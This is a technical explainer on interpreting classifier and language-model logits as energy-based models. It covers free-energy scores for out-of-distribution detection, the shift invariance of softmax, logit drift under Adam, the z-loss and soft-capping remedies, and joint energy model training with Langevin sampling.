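# Reading classifiers and language model heads as energy-based models

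## How logits become energies

A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinarily, the scores matter only through those probabilities. The energy-based reading treats each score as the negative of an energy, a number that is low when an input and an answer fit together. The total that normalizes the probabilities then gives a free energy that depends only on the input. Researchers use this free energy to flag inputs unlike the network's training data, to train classifiers that can also generate images, and to look for errors in the output of language models. Part of the energy-based reading is algebra and part is a hypothesis about trained networks, and the two are easy to confuse because they use the same formulas.

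### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x, say a photograph, and picks one of K labels. Its last layer produces K real numbers, f_1(x) to f_K(x), which the field calls logits. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(k|x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

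A language model ends the same way, with the text so far as x and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary as the labels. The softmax gives a probability for each possible next token.

The logarithm of the softmax denominator is called log-sum-exp, or LSE. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) note in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* that the derivative of the LSE with respect to any logit is that logit's softmax probability. In 16-bit half precision, exponentiating anything above about 11 overflows, so software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them first. The subtraction cancels in the softmax, but code for the LSE has to add the maximum back at the end.

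Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y|x) = LSE(x) − f_y(x) for an example x with correct label y. The loss is near zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe the gradient with respect to the logit f_k(x) as the gap between the predicted probability and the label, which is p(k|x) − 1 for the correct class and p(k|x) for every other class. Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct logit up and each wrong logit down, with the strongest downward push on the wrong labels that have the most probability.

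Take a network with three labels that produces the logits 5, 1 and 0 for some input.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.41 | 0.976 | −5 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.018 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 152.13, so the LSE is 5.02. The loss is 0.02 if A is the right answer and 5.02 if C is. The last column lists the logits with their signs flipped.

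### Energy-based models

An energy-based model starts from a function E(x) that gives every possible x a single number, low for plausible x and high for implausible ones. To get a probability density out of it, one exponentiates and normalizes:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Z is the partition function, a term from statistical physics. The approach is attractive because E can be almost any function. The difficulty is in computing Z, which covers every possible value of x. For 32 by 32 colour images with 256 levels per channel, there are about 10^7398 possible images. Dai and Du describe Z as "often unknown and intractable to compute". Comparing two inputs is much easier than finding the probability of one, since Z cancels in the ratio p(x)/p(x′).

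The idea entered neural networks from physics. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, built on earlier work by John Hopfield and studied networks of units that are either on or off. Each pattern of on and off units has an energy. The units switch at random under a rule that favours low energy, and if the network runs long enough, it reaches an equilibrium in which the log probabilities of two patterns differ by exactly their difference in energy (at temperature 1). Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, writes the normalizing sum over all possible binary patterns, so it has 2^n terms for n units. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, notes that the Nobel physics committee cited the Boltzmann machine first among Hinton's accomplishments.

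In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) gave the approach its general form and made it less dependent on probability. In their account, a model scores how well an input and an answer go together, and prediction means holding the input fixed and finding the answer with the lowest energy, which doesn't require a partition function. They warn that energies come in "arbitrary units", so energies from separately trained models are not directly comparable, and they advise against normalizing when the application doesn't need it.

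### Step one: an energy for each label

Now set E(x,k) = −f_k(x). The softmax becomes

p(k|x) = exp(−E(x,k)) / Σ_j exp(−E(x,j))

which is a Boltzmann distribution over the K labels, with the input held fixed. Its partition function is the softmax denominator. Call it the label partition function. It has K terms, and the network adds them up every time it computes a probability.

This step is exact for any architecture and any input, whether or not the network has been trained. It adds no information, because any distribution that gives every label some probability can be written in the same form by setting E(x,k) = −log p(k|x), plus any constant. LeCun and colleagues point out that whether the resulting numbers are good probability estimates depends on how the model learned its energies from data, not on the conversion formula.

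The free energy of the input is the negative logarithm of that same denominator, F(x) = −LSE(x). (The word comes from thermodynamics, and how much of its meaning survives the move is a separate matter.) Taking logarithms of the softmax gives the identity on which most later methods rest:

log p(k|x) = F(x) − E(x,k)

In the example, F is −5.02 and the energy of label A is −5, so the label's log probability is −0.02 and its probability is 0.976. The cross-entropy loss is the negative of the log probability, E(x,y) − F(x).

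Many functions besides the exponential would turn energies into positive numbers that sum to one, and LeCun and colleagues concede that choosing the exponential may look arbitrary. Cho's (2025) lecture notes, *Machine Learning*, which build a first course on energy functions, derive it from the principle of maximum entropy. The derivation looks for probabilities p_k that sum to one and maximize −Σ p_k E_k − Σ p_k log p_k. This favors low average energy and high entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p_k = −E_k plus a constant, and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is F(x). The result is the softmax, though a different measure of spread would give a different function.

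A simple bound shows what size of number to expect. The sum inside the LSE is at least as large as its largest term and at most K copies of it, so

max f ≤ LSE ≤ max f + log K

which for the example reads 5 ≤ 5.02 ≤ 6.10. The LSE touches the upper end only when all the logits are equal, and it sits near the lower end when one logit dominates. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) accordingly treats it as a soft version of the maximum. The book also gives the bound with a temperature T, a number that divides the logits before the exponentials. The scaled quantity T·log Σ exp(f_k/T) then lies within T·log K of the largest logit, and the slack vanishes as T goes to zero. At T = 1 the slack is at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

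The LSE exceeds the largest logit by exactly −log of the top probability, so for a confident prediction, F nearly equals the negated top logit. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) write this relation as log max p = F + max f and start from it to compare free energy with ordinary softmax confidence.

### Step two: an energy for the input

Nothing so far compares one input with another. In step one F(x) is bookkeeping, the number that makes the probabilities for a single x sum to one. Step two promotes it to an energy of x itself:

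p(x) = exp(−F(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−F(x)) dx

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, derive the density above by summing a joint density over inputs and labels, p(x,k) = exp f_k(x) / Z, over the labels. Dividing the joint density by that sum gives the ordinary softmax, because Z cancels.

This Z is the input partition function. It is one number for the whole network, whereas the softmax denominator, or label partition function, changes with each input. Because Z runs over all possible inputs, nobody can compute it for a network of realistic size. Dai and Du stress that a single energy function can define a conditional model or a joint one, depending only on which partition function one divides by. Here, dividing by Z instead of the sum over labels gives a model of the data rather than a classifier.

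Grathwohl and colleagues conclude that there is "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". This is nearly right as a statement about definitions, but it requires Z to be finite, a condition that LeCun and colleagues attach to any such conversion. The condition fails for a linear classifier with unbounded inputs but holds when inputs are pixel values in a fixed range. A more serious problem is that the hidden density need not resemble the distribution of real inputs. Cross-entropy depends only on p(k|x), and the same p(k|x) is compatible with any density over x, because adding the same number to every logit of an input changes F but not the class probabilities. A network's label predictions, however accurate, are therefore no evidence for step two. Evidence for that step has to come from training that targets the density or from experiments on trained networks.

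Much of the interest in F comes from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those that come from a different source than the training data. This doesn't require computing the intractable Z, because a detector only has to rank inputs. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) argues that log Z is the same for every input, so one can drop it and use F(x) as a stand-in for −log p(x). Whether the resulting ranking is useful is still an open question for each network.

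### Signs

If the score works, a high value of F(x) = −LSE(x) indicates an unfamiliar input. The example input has F = −5.02. An input whose three logits are all zero has a higher value, F = −1.10, so it would count as the less familiar of the two.

Sign conventions vary across the literature. Liu and colleagues use the same formula and also treat high values as out-of-distribution (OOD), but their detector thresholds −F, so familiar inputs get the higher score. When discussing the loss, they also call the log-sum with a plus sign "free energy". LeCun and colleagues define free energy with the plus sign throughout, and the outputs of their multiclass network are penalties, so the classifier picks the class with the smallest output. Cho's networks also output energies directly. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the minus sign and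 treats high energy as evidence that an input is OOD. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the same formula with the minus sign and credits it to Liu and colleagues, but states that OOD inputs usually get the lower score. This is the reverse of what Liu and colleagues report and is probably a mistake.

Evaluating the formula at the logits 5, 1 and 0 usually shows whether it is F or the LSE, since F gives −5.02 and the LSE gives 5.02.

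### Measuring detection and calibration

Two measures are standard for OOD detectors. The first, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve shows, for one threshold, what share of the positives the detector catches (the true positive rate) and what share of the negatives it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes it more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs have F values of −9, −7 and −4, and two unfamiliar ones have −5 and −3. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. Reversing the sign of F in this example would give 0.17, so an AUROC well below 0.5 is a good reason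 to check the sign.

The second is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, or FPR95. Lower is better, and an uninformative detector scores about 0.95, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Papers differ on which inputs count as "positive". In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), the familiar inputs are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In *MorphSNN* (2026), the OOD inputs are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

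The two definitions can give very different numbers. Suppose a tenth of the familiar inputs score above every OOD input and the other nine tenths score below all of them. To accept 95% of the familiar inputs, the detector must also accept every OOD input, so the FPR95 is 100% under the first definition. It is 10% under the second. The AUROC is 0.90 either way. Liu and colleagues use the first definition.

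A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Beyond ECE* (2026) defines it as the average absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence across equal-width confidence bins, usually 15, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. If half the predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have a mean confidence of 0.65 and are right 65% of the time, the ECE is 0.05.

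A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, always with confidence 0.1, has an ECE of about zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the model's own confidence ratings from 0 to 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% in relative terms, because many ratings were concentrated at a few values, such as 95 and 100, and small shifts in the bin edges moved many of them into different bins at once. Softmax probabilities are less concentrated, but small differences in ECE between two methods are still somewhat suspect.

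## What training fixes in the logits and what it leaves free

Adding 5 to each of the logits 5, 1 and 0 gives 10, 6 and 5. The softmax probabilities are the same for both lists (0.976, 0.018 and 0.007), but the free energy F drops from −5.02 to −10.02. If exp(−F) is read as an unnormalized density over inputs, that density rises by a factor of e^5, about 148.

A common shift c multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^c, and the factor cancels:

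exp(f_k + c) / Σ_j exp(f_j + c) = exp f_k / Σ_j exp f_j

Adding c to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the LSE by c, so F falls by c. Lee-Jenkins (2025), in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*, notes that both facts hold at any temperature, provided the LSE is scaled by T. The shift can also differ between inputs, which causes a problem for the density reading.

### One classifier, any density

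Take any classifier with logits f_k(x) and any density g(x) that is positive everywhere. Add to all the logits of each input the number

c(x) = log g(x) − LSE(f(x))

Adding c(x) to every logit changes the LSE to LSE(f(x)) + c(x), which equals log g(x). So exp(−F(x)) = g(x) for the modified network. Since g integrates to one, the input partition function is 1 and the input density that the classifier defines is g. The class probabilities for every input are unchanged, so the two networks have the same accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy on any dataset.

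For a classifier of handwritten digits, g could concentrate on handwritten digits or equally on photographs of dogs. In the second case, a free-energy detector would flag the digits and accept the dogs. The choice of g can therefore move the detector's AUROC close to 1 or close to 0 without changing the classifier's predictions.

The construction shows that we can't infer densities from predictions alone, but it doesn't show that F is arbitrary in networks that people actually train, where the architecture and optimizer also influence it. Grathwohl and colleagues call the shift an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" and use it to represent the density over inputs, with a separate training term to fit that density to data.

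### The gradient sums to zero

Ordinary classifier training has no such term. The cross-entropy gradient on the logits, p_k − 1[k is the label], sums to zero over the classes because the probabilities sum to one and the indicator is 1 only for the correct class. For the logits 5, 1 and 0 with A as the correct label, the three components are −0.02444, 0.01787 and 0.00657. If C is correct, they are 0.97556, 0.01787 and −0.99343. The first and third are then much larger in magnitude, but the sum is still zero.

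The components of the loss gradient with respect to the logits sum to the slope of the loss when all logits move together. This slope is zero everywhere, so the gradient never changes the common shift directly. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, points out that monitoring the cross-entropy during training therefore can't reveal a drift in the shift.

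F changes during training for two reasons. First, the loss acts on the differences between logits, and F depends on those differences too. Second, an input's logits are computed from weights that all inputs share, so an update to those weights can move the shift as a side effect. How much it moves depends on the optimizer.

### The shift under plain gradient descent

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. The network turns the input x into a feature vector h(x), and each class k has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k. The logit for class k is f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k, so the average of the logits is w̄·h(x) + b̄, where w̄ is the average weight vector and b̄ is the average bias.

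The gradient for w_k is (p_k − 1[k is the label])·h(x). For every training example, these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each gradient, so the sum of the class weight vectors keeps its initial value, however much the individual vectors change. Momentum uses a running total of past gradients, which also sums to zero over the classes, so the sum of the weight vectors still stays constant. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves both cases for the output layer of a language model. The sum of the biases stays constant for the same reason.

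*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives the result as one of several conservation laws of training, by analogy with Noether's theorem in physics, which links each symmetry of a system to a conserved quantity. The symmetry here is that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Under weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the sum decays as e^(−λt) regardless of the data, where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. In experiments with VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. With very high momentum (0.99), the sums oscillated on their way to zero, which the theory also predicts.

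The decay can be slow. Their runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 passes over 100,000 images in batches of 256, which makes t about 3,900. By the formula, a weight decay of 10^−4 leaves 68% of the initial sum at the end of training, while 5×10^−3 leaves almost none.

The average of the weight vectors is usually small at initialization. If the K vectors start out random and independent with mean zero, the length of their average is about 1/√K of the typical length, which is 3% for a thousand classes and 32% for ten. So for a classifier with many classes, trained by gradient descent with or without momentum, it is a fair approximation that the logits of each input average to zero. With ten classes, the approximation needs some weight decay to shrink the average further.

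### What free energy contains when the logits average zero

In that case F is a function of the probabilities. Averaging log p(k|x) = f_k(x) − LSE(x) over the K classes removes the logits, since they average zero, and leaves −LSE(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to p(·|x), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is −log K minus that same average. Putting the two together gives

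−F(x) = log K + KL(uniform ‖ p(·|x))

Subtracting 2 from each of the logits 5, 1 and 0 gives 3, −1 and −2, which sum to zero and have the same probabilities. Their exponentials add up to 20.589, so the LSE is 3.025. The log probabilities are −0.025, −4.025 and −5.025, with an average of −3.025. Since log 3 = 1.099, the divergence is 3.025 − 1.099 = 1.926. Adding log 3 back gives 3.025, which equals the LSE.

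For logits with any average m(x), the identity gains one term:

−F(x) = m(x) + log K + KL(uniform ‖ p(·|x))

Any information in F beyond the predicted probabilities comes from m(x). If m is the same for all inputs (zero, for example), the supposed density over inputs measures only how uneven those probabilities are, and the "least likely" input is one to which the classifier assigns every class equal probability.

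F still differs from the top probability, the usual confidence score, because the divergence weighs all classes equally and is therefore sensitive to how small the small probabilities are. For example, two inputs with centred logits can both have a top probability of 0.9 but different values of F. If the other two classes have probabilities of 0.05 each, −F is 2.03. If they have 0.099 and 0.001, −F is 3.11. A detector based on F can thus beat one based on the top probability without using any information beyond the full list of probabilities, and such a win isn't evidence for the density reading.

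Anyone who has the logits can easily test whether the shift contributes to the detector's performance. The test is to subtract each input's average logit from all of its logits, recompute F and run the detector again. If performance stays the same, the shift contributed nothing.

### Adam and shared embeddings

Language models rarely meet the conditions for conservation. Most developers train them with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. The averaged gradients still sum to zero over the vocabulary before this division, but generally not after it, because the divisors differ. They differ a great deal because some tokens are far more common than others. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the running average of the squared gradient, whose square root is the divisor, was roughly proportional to the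 token's frequency (a linear fit had an average R² of 0.85).

So the average output vector drifts. In a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters, its length was 1.10 after training on 5 billion tokens, 1.58 after 10 billion and 2.14 after 20 billion. By then it was 82% as long as a typical token's vector, so most of each vector was common to the whole vocabulary. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each token's divisor with the average over the vocabulary, the length after 20 billion tokens was 0.11 instead of 2.14, which is strong evidence that the uneven divisors cause the drift.

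These models also used tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix embeds input tokens and scores output tokens. Tying is a second way for conservation to fail, even without Adam. The gradient from the output side sums to zero over the vocabulary, but the same vectors also receive a gradient from their use as inputs, which need not sum to zero. A third exception is training that deliberately fits the density, as joint energy models do.

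Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) note in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the average logit is μ·h, where μ is the average output vector. This average varies with the context because h does. F in a language model may well therefore contain something that the probabilities lack, but the extra part is a by-product of how Adam treats rare and common tokens. Experiments are needed to find out whether it carries any useful information about the text.

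### Why developers control the shift

The drift is harmful only because computers round numbers. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) shows that, in exact arithmetic, removing μ changes neither the predictions nor the gradients that flow back into the rest of the network. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg give the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128, where the first token should have a probability of 0.142. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16, the standard 16-bit format for large training runs, can represent only whole numbers, so 128.5 rounds to 128 and the probability drops to 0.091. If the shift were removed before rounding, the logits would be 0.5 and 0, which bfloat16 stores exactly.

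Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens at a deliberately high learning rate and varied the precision of the output layer. The runs with the lowest precision broke down first, and those with mixed precision somewhat later. All five runs with 32-bit precision stayed stable, although their logits also grew. Replacing AdamW with momentum gradient descent in the output layer alone kept the logits nearly flat and prevented the breakdown, as one would expect from the conservation law. The models were small and the training conditions artificially harsh, and Chen and colleagues concede that the findings may not fully carry over to large models.

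Developers of large models mostly use one of two other remedies, and both act on the quantity that free-energy scores read.

### Z-loss

Z-loss adds a penalty of λ(log Z)² to the training loss for each token, where Z is the softmax denominator. Since log Z is the LSE, the penalty is λF². With the usual λ of 10^−4, the penalty is 0.0025 for the logits 5, 1 and 0 and 0.0100 for the logits 10, 6 and 5, even though both lists give the same cross-entropy. Its gradient on logit k is 2λ·log Z·p_k, which sums to 2λ·log Z over the vocabulary. This sum is the penalty's slope when all logits shift by the same amount. It is only 0.002 for the second list, but the slope of cross-entropy in that direction is zero.

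If training reduced the penalty to zero, F would be zero for every context and each logit would equal its log probability. Setting F = 0 in the identity gives an average logit of m = −log V − KL for a vocabulary of V tokens. With the 50,304 tokens that Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg used, m would be at most −10.8. They found negative averages in their z-loss models.

Kim studies a version of the penalty that pulls log Z towards log V instead of zero. If the logits were also centred, this penalty would become λ·KL², which penalises confident predictions. With the shift left free, the model can satisfy the penalty by adding a constant to every logit, which doesn't change its predictions. Kim also notes that with tied embeddings, the penalty's gradient changes the input embeddings too, so it affects how the model represents input tokens.

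In a model trained with z-loss, a hallucination or OOD score based on F depends on the variation in F that remains despite the penalty. That variation may still be informative, because the penalty applies only to training text and F can move away from zero elsewhere, though it could move in either direction.

Kim traces the z-loss penalty to Mesh TensorFlow, a Google software library from 2018, and to Google's language model PaLM. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg list OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Chameleon as open models trained with it, and Baichuan 2 as one trained with a variant that penalizes the square of the largest logit. According to the write-up from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, developers usually add z-loss to keep training from diverging, though Marin's own 8-billion-parameter run had no significant stability problems. The entry in Marin's *Selected Experiment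 Reports* reads: "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Chen and colleagues report that the latest Marin recipe still includes z-loss and that tests without it showed substantially worse results.

### Soft-capping

Soft-capping changes the model itself. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each final logit f with 30·tanh(f/30), which is close to f when f is near 0 and levels off at ±30. This keeps F between −30 − log V and 30 − log V.

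The cap also breaks the shift invariance of the logits that go into it. Capping logits of 5, 1 and 0 gives a top probability of 0.974. Adding 30 to each before the cap lowers the top probability to 0.717, because the curve is flatter there and shrinks the differences between them. Cross-entropy therefore depends on the shift of the uncapped logits, though it is still unchanged by adding a constant to the capped ones. Anyone who reports F computed from the "raw logits" of such a model needs to specify whether those logits are capped or uncapped.

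The distortion matters in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests a formula that predicts the effects of edits to a model's hidden states. Its median error was between 2.1% and 5.6% on models without a cap and 28% on Gemma 2, which has one.

The documentation of Google's Gemma library lists no cap for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but Gemma 4 has one again, at 30. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model for mathematical reasoning, describes a different curve, 23·σ((f+5)/7.5), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The model's final logits all lie between 0 and 23, so they cannot average zero, and F is negative for every text.

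| Model | Control on the final logits | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Chameleon, Marin | z-loss | pulled towards 0 on training text |
| Baichuan 2 | penalty on the squared largest logit | pulled towards the range −log V to 0 on training text |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 4 | 30·tanh(f/30) | between −30 − log V and 30 − log V |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | no cap | no bound from a cap |
| Limite 1B | 23·σ((f+5)/7.5) | between −23 − log V and −log V |

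Free energies from two of these models are thus not comparable, and a threshold tuned on one has no meaning for another.

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg propose a third remedy, subtracting μ from every output vector after each training step. They compared the methods on models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. Z-loss runs sometimes diverged at the highest rates, while centring did about as well as soft-capping. Centring sets the average logit to exactly zero. If centring becomes common, the free energy of one prediction step will by design be a function of that step's probabilities, so free energy could improve a score only by using those probabilities in a new way.

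### When only log-probabilities are available

Many users access a language model through an interface that returns log-probabilities instead of logits. A log-probability is the logit minus the LSE, and this subtraction cancels any shift shared by all the logits. The LSE of the full list of log-probabilities is therefore log 1 = 0 for every input.

Some uses of the logits don't need the information that the softmax discards. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) observe in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that although the softmax has no inverse, dividing the logits by a temperature T to adjust a model's confidence gives the same results as dividing the log-probabilities by T. The same is true of any other calculation that depends only on differences between the logits of one input.

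Computing F requires the raw logits unless they are known to be centred. The same is true of scores such as spilled energy that also depend on how the shift varies along a text. If the logits are centred, F equals the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, so an interface that returns only the top few log-probabilities isn't enough to compute it.

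## Joint energy models: one network as classifier and density

Cross-entropy does not directly constrain the common shift, so training an ordinary classifier does not necessarily give real images a low free energy. In 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the joint energy model (JEM), an ordinary classifier network trained with a second loss term that fits exp(−F(x)) to the data distribution. Xie and others had already interpreted logits as energies in 2016, but they used them to define a separate density of images within each class, and turning those densities into a classifier takes extra parameters.

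### The loss and its gradient

The joint density p(x,y) = exp f_y(x) / Z splits into two factors, which become a sum after taking logarithms:

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the negative of the usual cross-entropy. The second is −F(x) − log Z, where Z is the intractable input partition function. Training needs only the gradient of log Z with respect to the network's weights, and that gradient has a convenient form:

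∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇ exp(−F(x)) dx = −∫ p(x) ∇F(x) dx

The last integral is an average of ∇F over images drawn from the model's own density. Writing x̂ for such an image, the gradient of the loss −log p(x) is

∇[−log p(x)] = ∇F(x) − average of ∇F(x̂)

A step of gradient descent therefore lowers F on a real image and raises it on images that are likely under the model. If the model's density matched the data, the two averages would cancel and F would stop changing. In code, the term is F(x) − F(x̂), with x̂ held constant while the weights change.

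The derivative of F(x) with respect to the logit f_k(x) is −p(k|x). These derivatives sum to −1 over the classes for a real image x, and the corresponding derivatives of −F(x̂) sum to +1 for a sample x̂. The cross-entropy gradient sums to zero, so the new term, unlike cross-entropy, acts directly on the common shift. It determines every input's shift up to a single constant for the whole network, because adding the same number to the logits of all inputs leaves F(x) − F(x̂) unchanged.

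For a real image, the two terms add up to −f_y(x), because the LSE in the cross-entropy cancels against F(x). For the logits 5, 1 and 0 with A as the correct label, the cross-entropy gradient is −0.024, 0.018 and 0.007, the free-energy gradient is −0.976, −0.018 and −0.007, and the total is −1, 0 and 0. The joint loss on that image therefore raises the correct logit at a constant rate, however confident the network already is, and does not change the wrong logits. Only the loss term for the samples lowers the logits, so a poor sampler can damage the classifier as well as the density.

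Grathwohl and colleagues split the joint density this way because the cross-entropy part can be computed exactly, so sampling errors enter only through the other part. They also tried the opposite split, log p(x|y) + log p(y), in which each class has its own density with its own unknown constant. With that split, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

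### The training loop

To draw x̂, JEM uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly moves an image towards lower free energy and adds a little random noise:

x̂_{t+1} = x̂_t − (α/2) ∇F(x̂_t) + noise with variance α

Here the gradient is with respect to the pixels, and the weights stay fixed. If the step size shrank steadily over infinitely many steps, the images would follow the density p(x). Each step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, which makes long chains impractical.

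JEM gets by with 20 steps per update because it keeps a replay buffer of 10,000 images from earlier updates and continues from those. One pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw labelled images from the dataset and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Draw starting images from the buffer, replacing each with uniform noise with a probability of 5%.
3. Take 20 Langevin steps on their pixels.
4. Add F(x) − F(x̂) to the cross-entropy and update the weights.
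5. Put the new images back in the buffer.

At a 5% restart rate, a chain lasts for 20 visits on average, or 400 Langevin steps, and the weights keep changing during that time. The pseudocode in the original paper gives the generative term with the opposite sign, so minimizing it as written raises the free energy of real images.

The network was a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 28 layers and no batch normalization. Training took about 36 hours on a single GPU.

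### What short chains do to the density

The sampler departs from the theory in two ways, the first of which is the noise. Grathwohl and colleagues set α to 2, which calls for noise with a standard deviation of 1.41. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the image, and they used 0.01 instead. For small steps, that ratio of noise to step size corresponds to sampling from exp(−F/T) with a temperature T of 1/20,000 instead of 1. The procedure is close to plain gradient descent, and they acknowledge that it is no longer a valid sampler for p(x).

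The second is the length of the chains. Dai and Du explain that short chains stay near their starting points, so they rarely reach distant low-energy regions, and training rarely corrects those regions. A network can give a very low free energy to a region of meaningless images without affecting the loss, as long as no chain reaches it. Continuing old chains from a buffer lets them travel farther, but their samples then partly reflect earlier weights.

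Training settles when the sampler's output resembles the data, but the distribution of that output can differ from p(x). Dai and Du note that with short chains restarted from noise, the energy and its sampler together make a valid image generator even if the energy is not an accurate density. Realistic samples are therefore good evidence that the combination works, but weak evidence that F alone gives an accurate density.

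Grathwohl and colleagues saw signs of this in their own model. Samples almost always looked like frogs if their chains had run for a short time and like cars if their chains had run for a long time. The 100 generated images with the lowest F were all cars, and within each class the images with the lowest F showed centered objects on a white background. A true density could be higher for images with plain backgrounds, since simple images can be individually more probable than complicated ones. The link between class and chain length is harder to explain this way, and they call it a likely degeneracy of the method.

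### Why training diverges

The term F(x) − F(x̂) has no lower limit. With a weak sampler, once the network can easily tell samples from data, it can keep driving their energies apart without learning anything about images. Exact samples prevent this, because any region given too low an energy immediately produces more samples. Grathwohl and colleagues describe a "stable region" of training in which real and generated images have similar energies.

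They traced many failures to single images. Occasionally the buffer supplied an image with higher energy than random noise, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others. Clipping gradients, clipping energies and skipping such images all failed to stabilize training without hurting the results. Lowering the learning rate and taking more Langevin steps stabilized it but slowed learning. They mostly restarted from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of steps to 40. Starting every chain from fresh noise was more stable per step but needed at least 80 steps, and even those runs eventually diverged.

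Developers can't monitor the likelihood for early signs that training is failing, because it contains the intractable normalizing constant Z. They can inspect the samples if the data are images, but other kinds of data have no check that easy.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Two scores are common for generated images. The inception score rises when a pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, collected the figures below and added results for their own improved version of JEM. For that version, M is the number of full passes through the network per sampling run.

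| Model | Accuracy | Inception score | FID | Speed relative to JEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, classifier only | 95.8% | – | – | – |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.76 | 38.4 | 1 |
| JEM++, M = 5 | 91.1% | 7.81 | 37.9 | 2.4 |
| JEM++, M = 10 | 93.5% | 8.29 | 37.1 | 1.5 |
| JEM++, M = 20 | 94.1% | 8.11 | 38.0 | 0.92 |
| VERA, accurate setting | 93.2% | 8.11 | 30.5 | 2.8 |
| VERA, generative setting | 76.1% | 8.00 | 27.5 | 2.8 |
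| SNGAN, generator only | – | 8.59 | 25.5 | – |
| NCSN, generator only | – | 8.91 | 25.3 | – |

JEM lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing batch normalization lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%, and adding the density term lowered it by another 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell 2 points, from 74.2% to 72.2%. Grathwohl and colleagues also reported better calibration and OOD detection.

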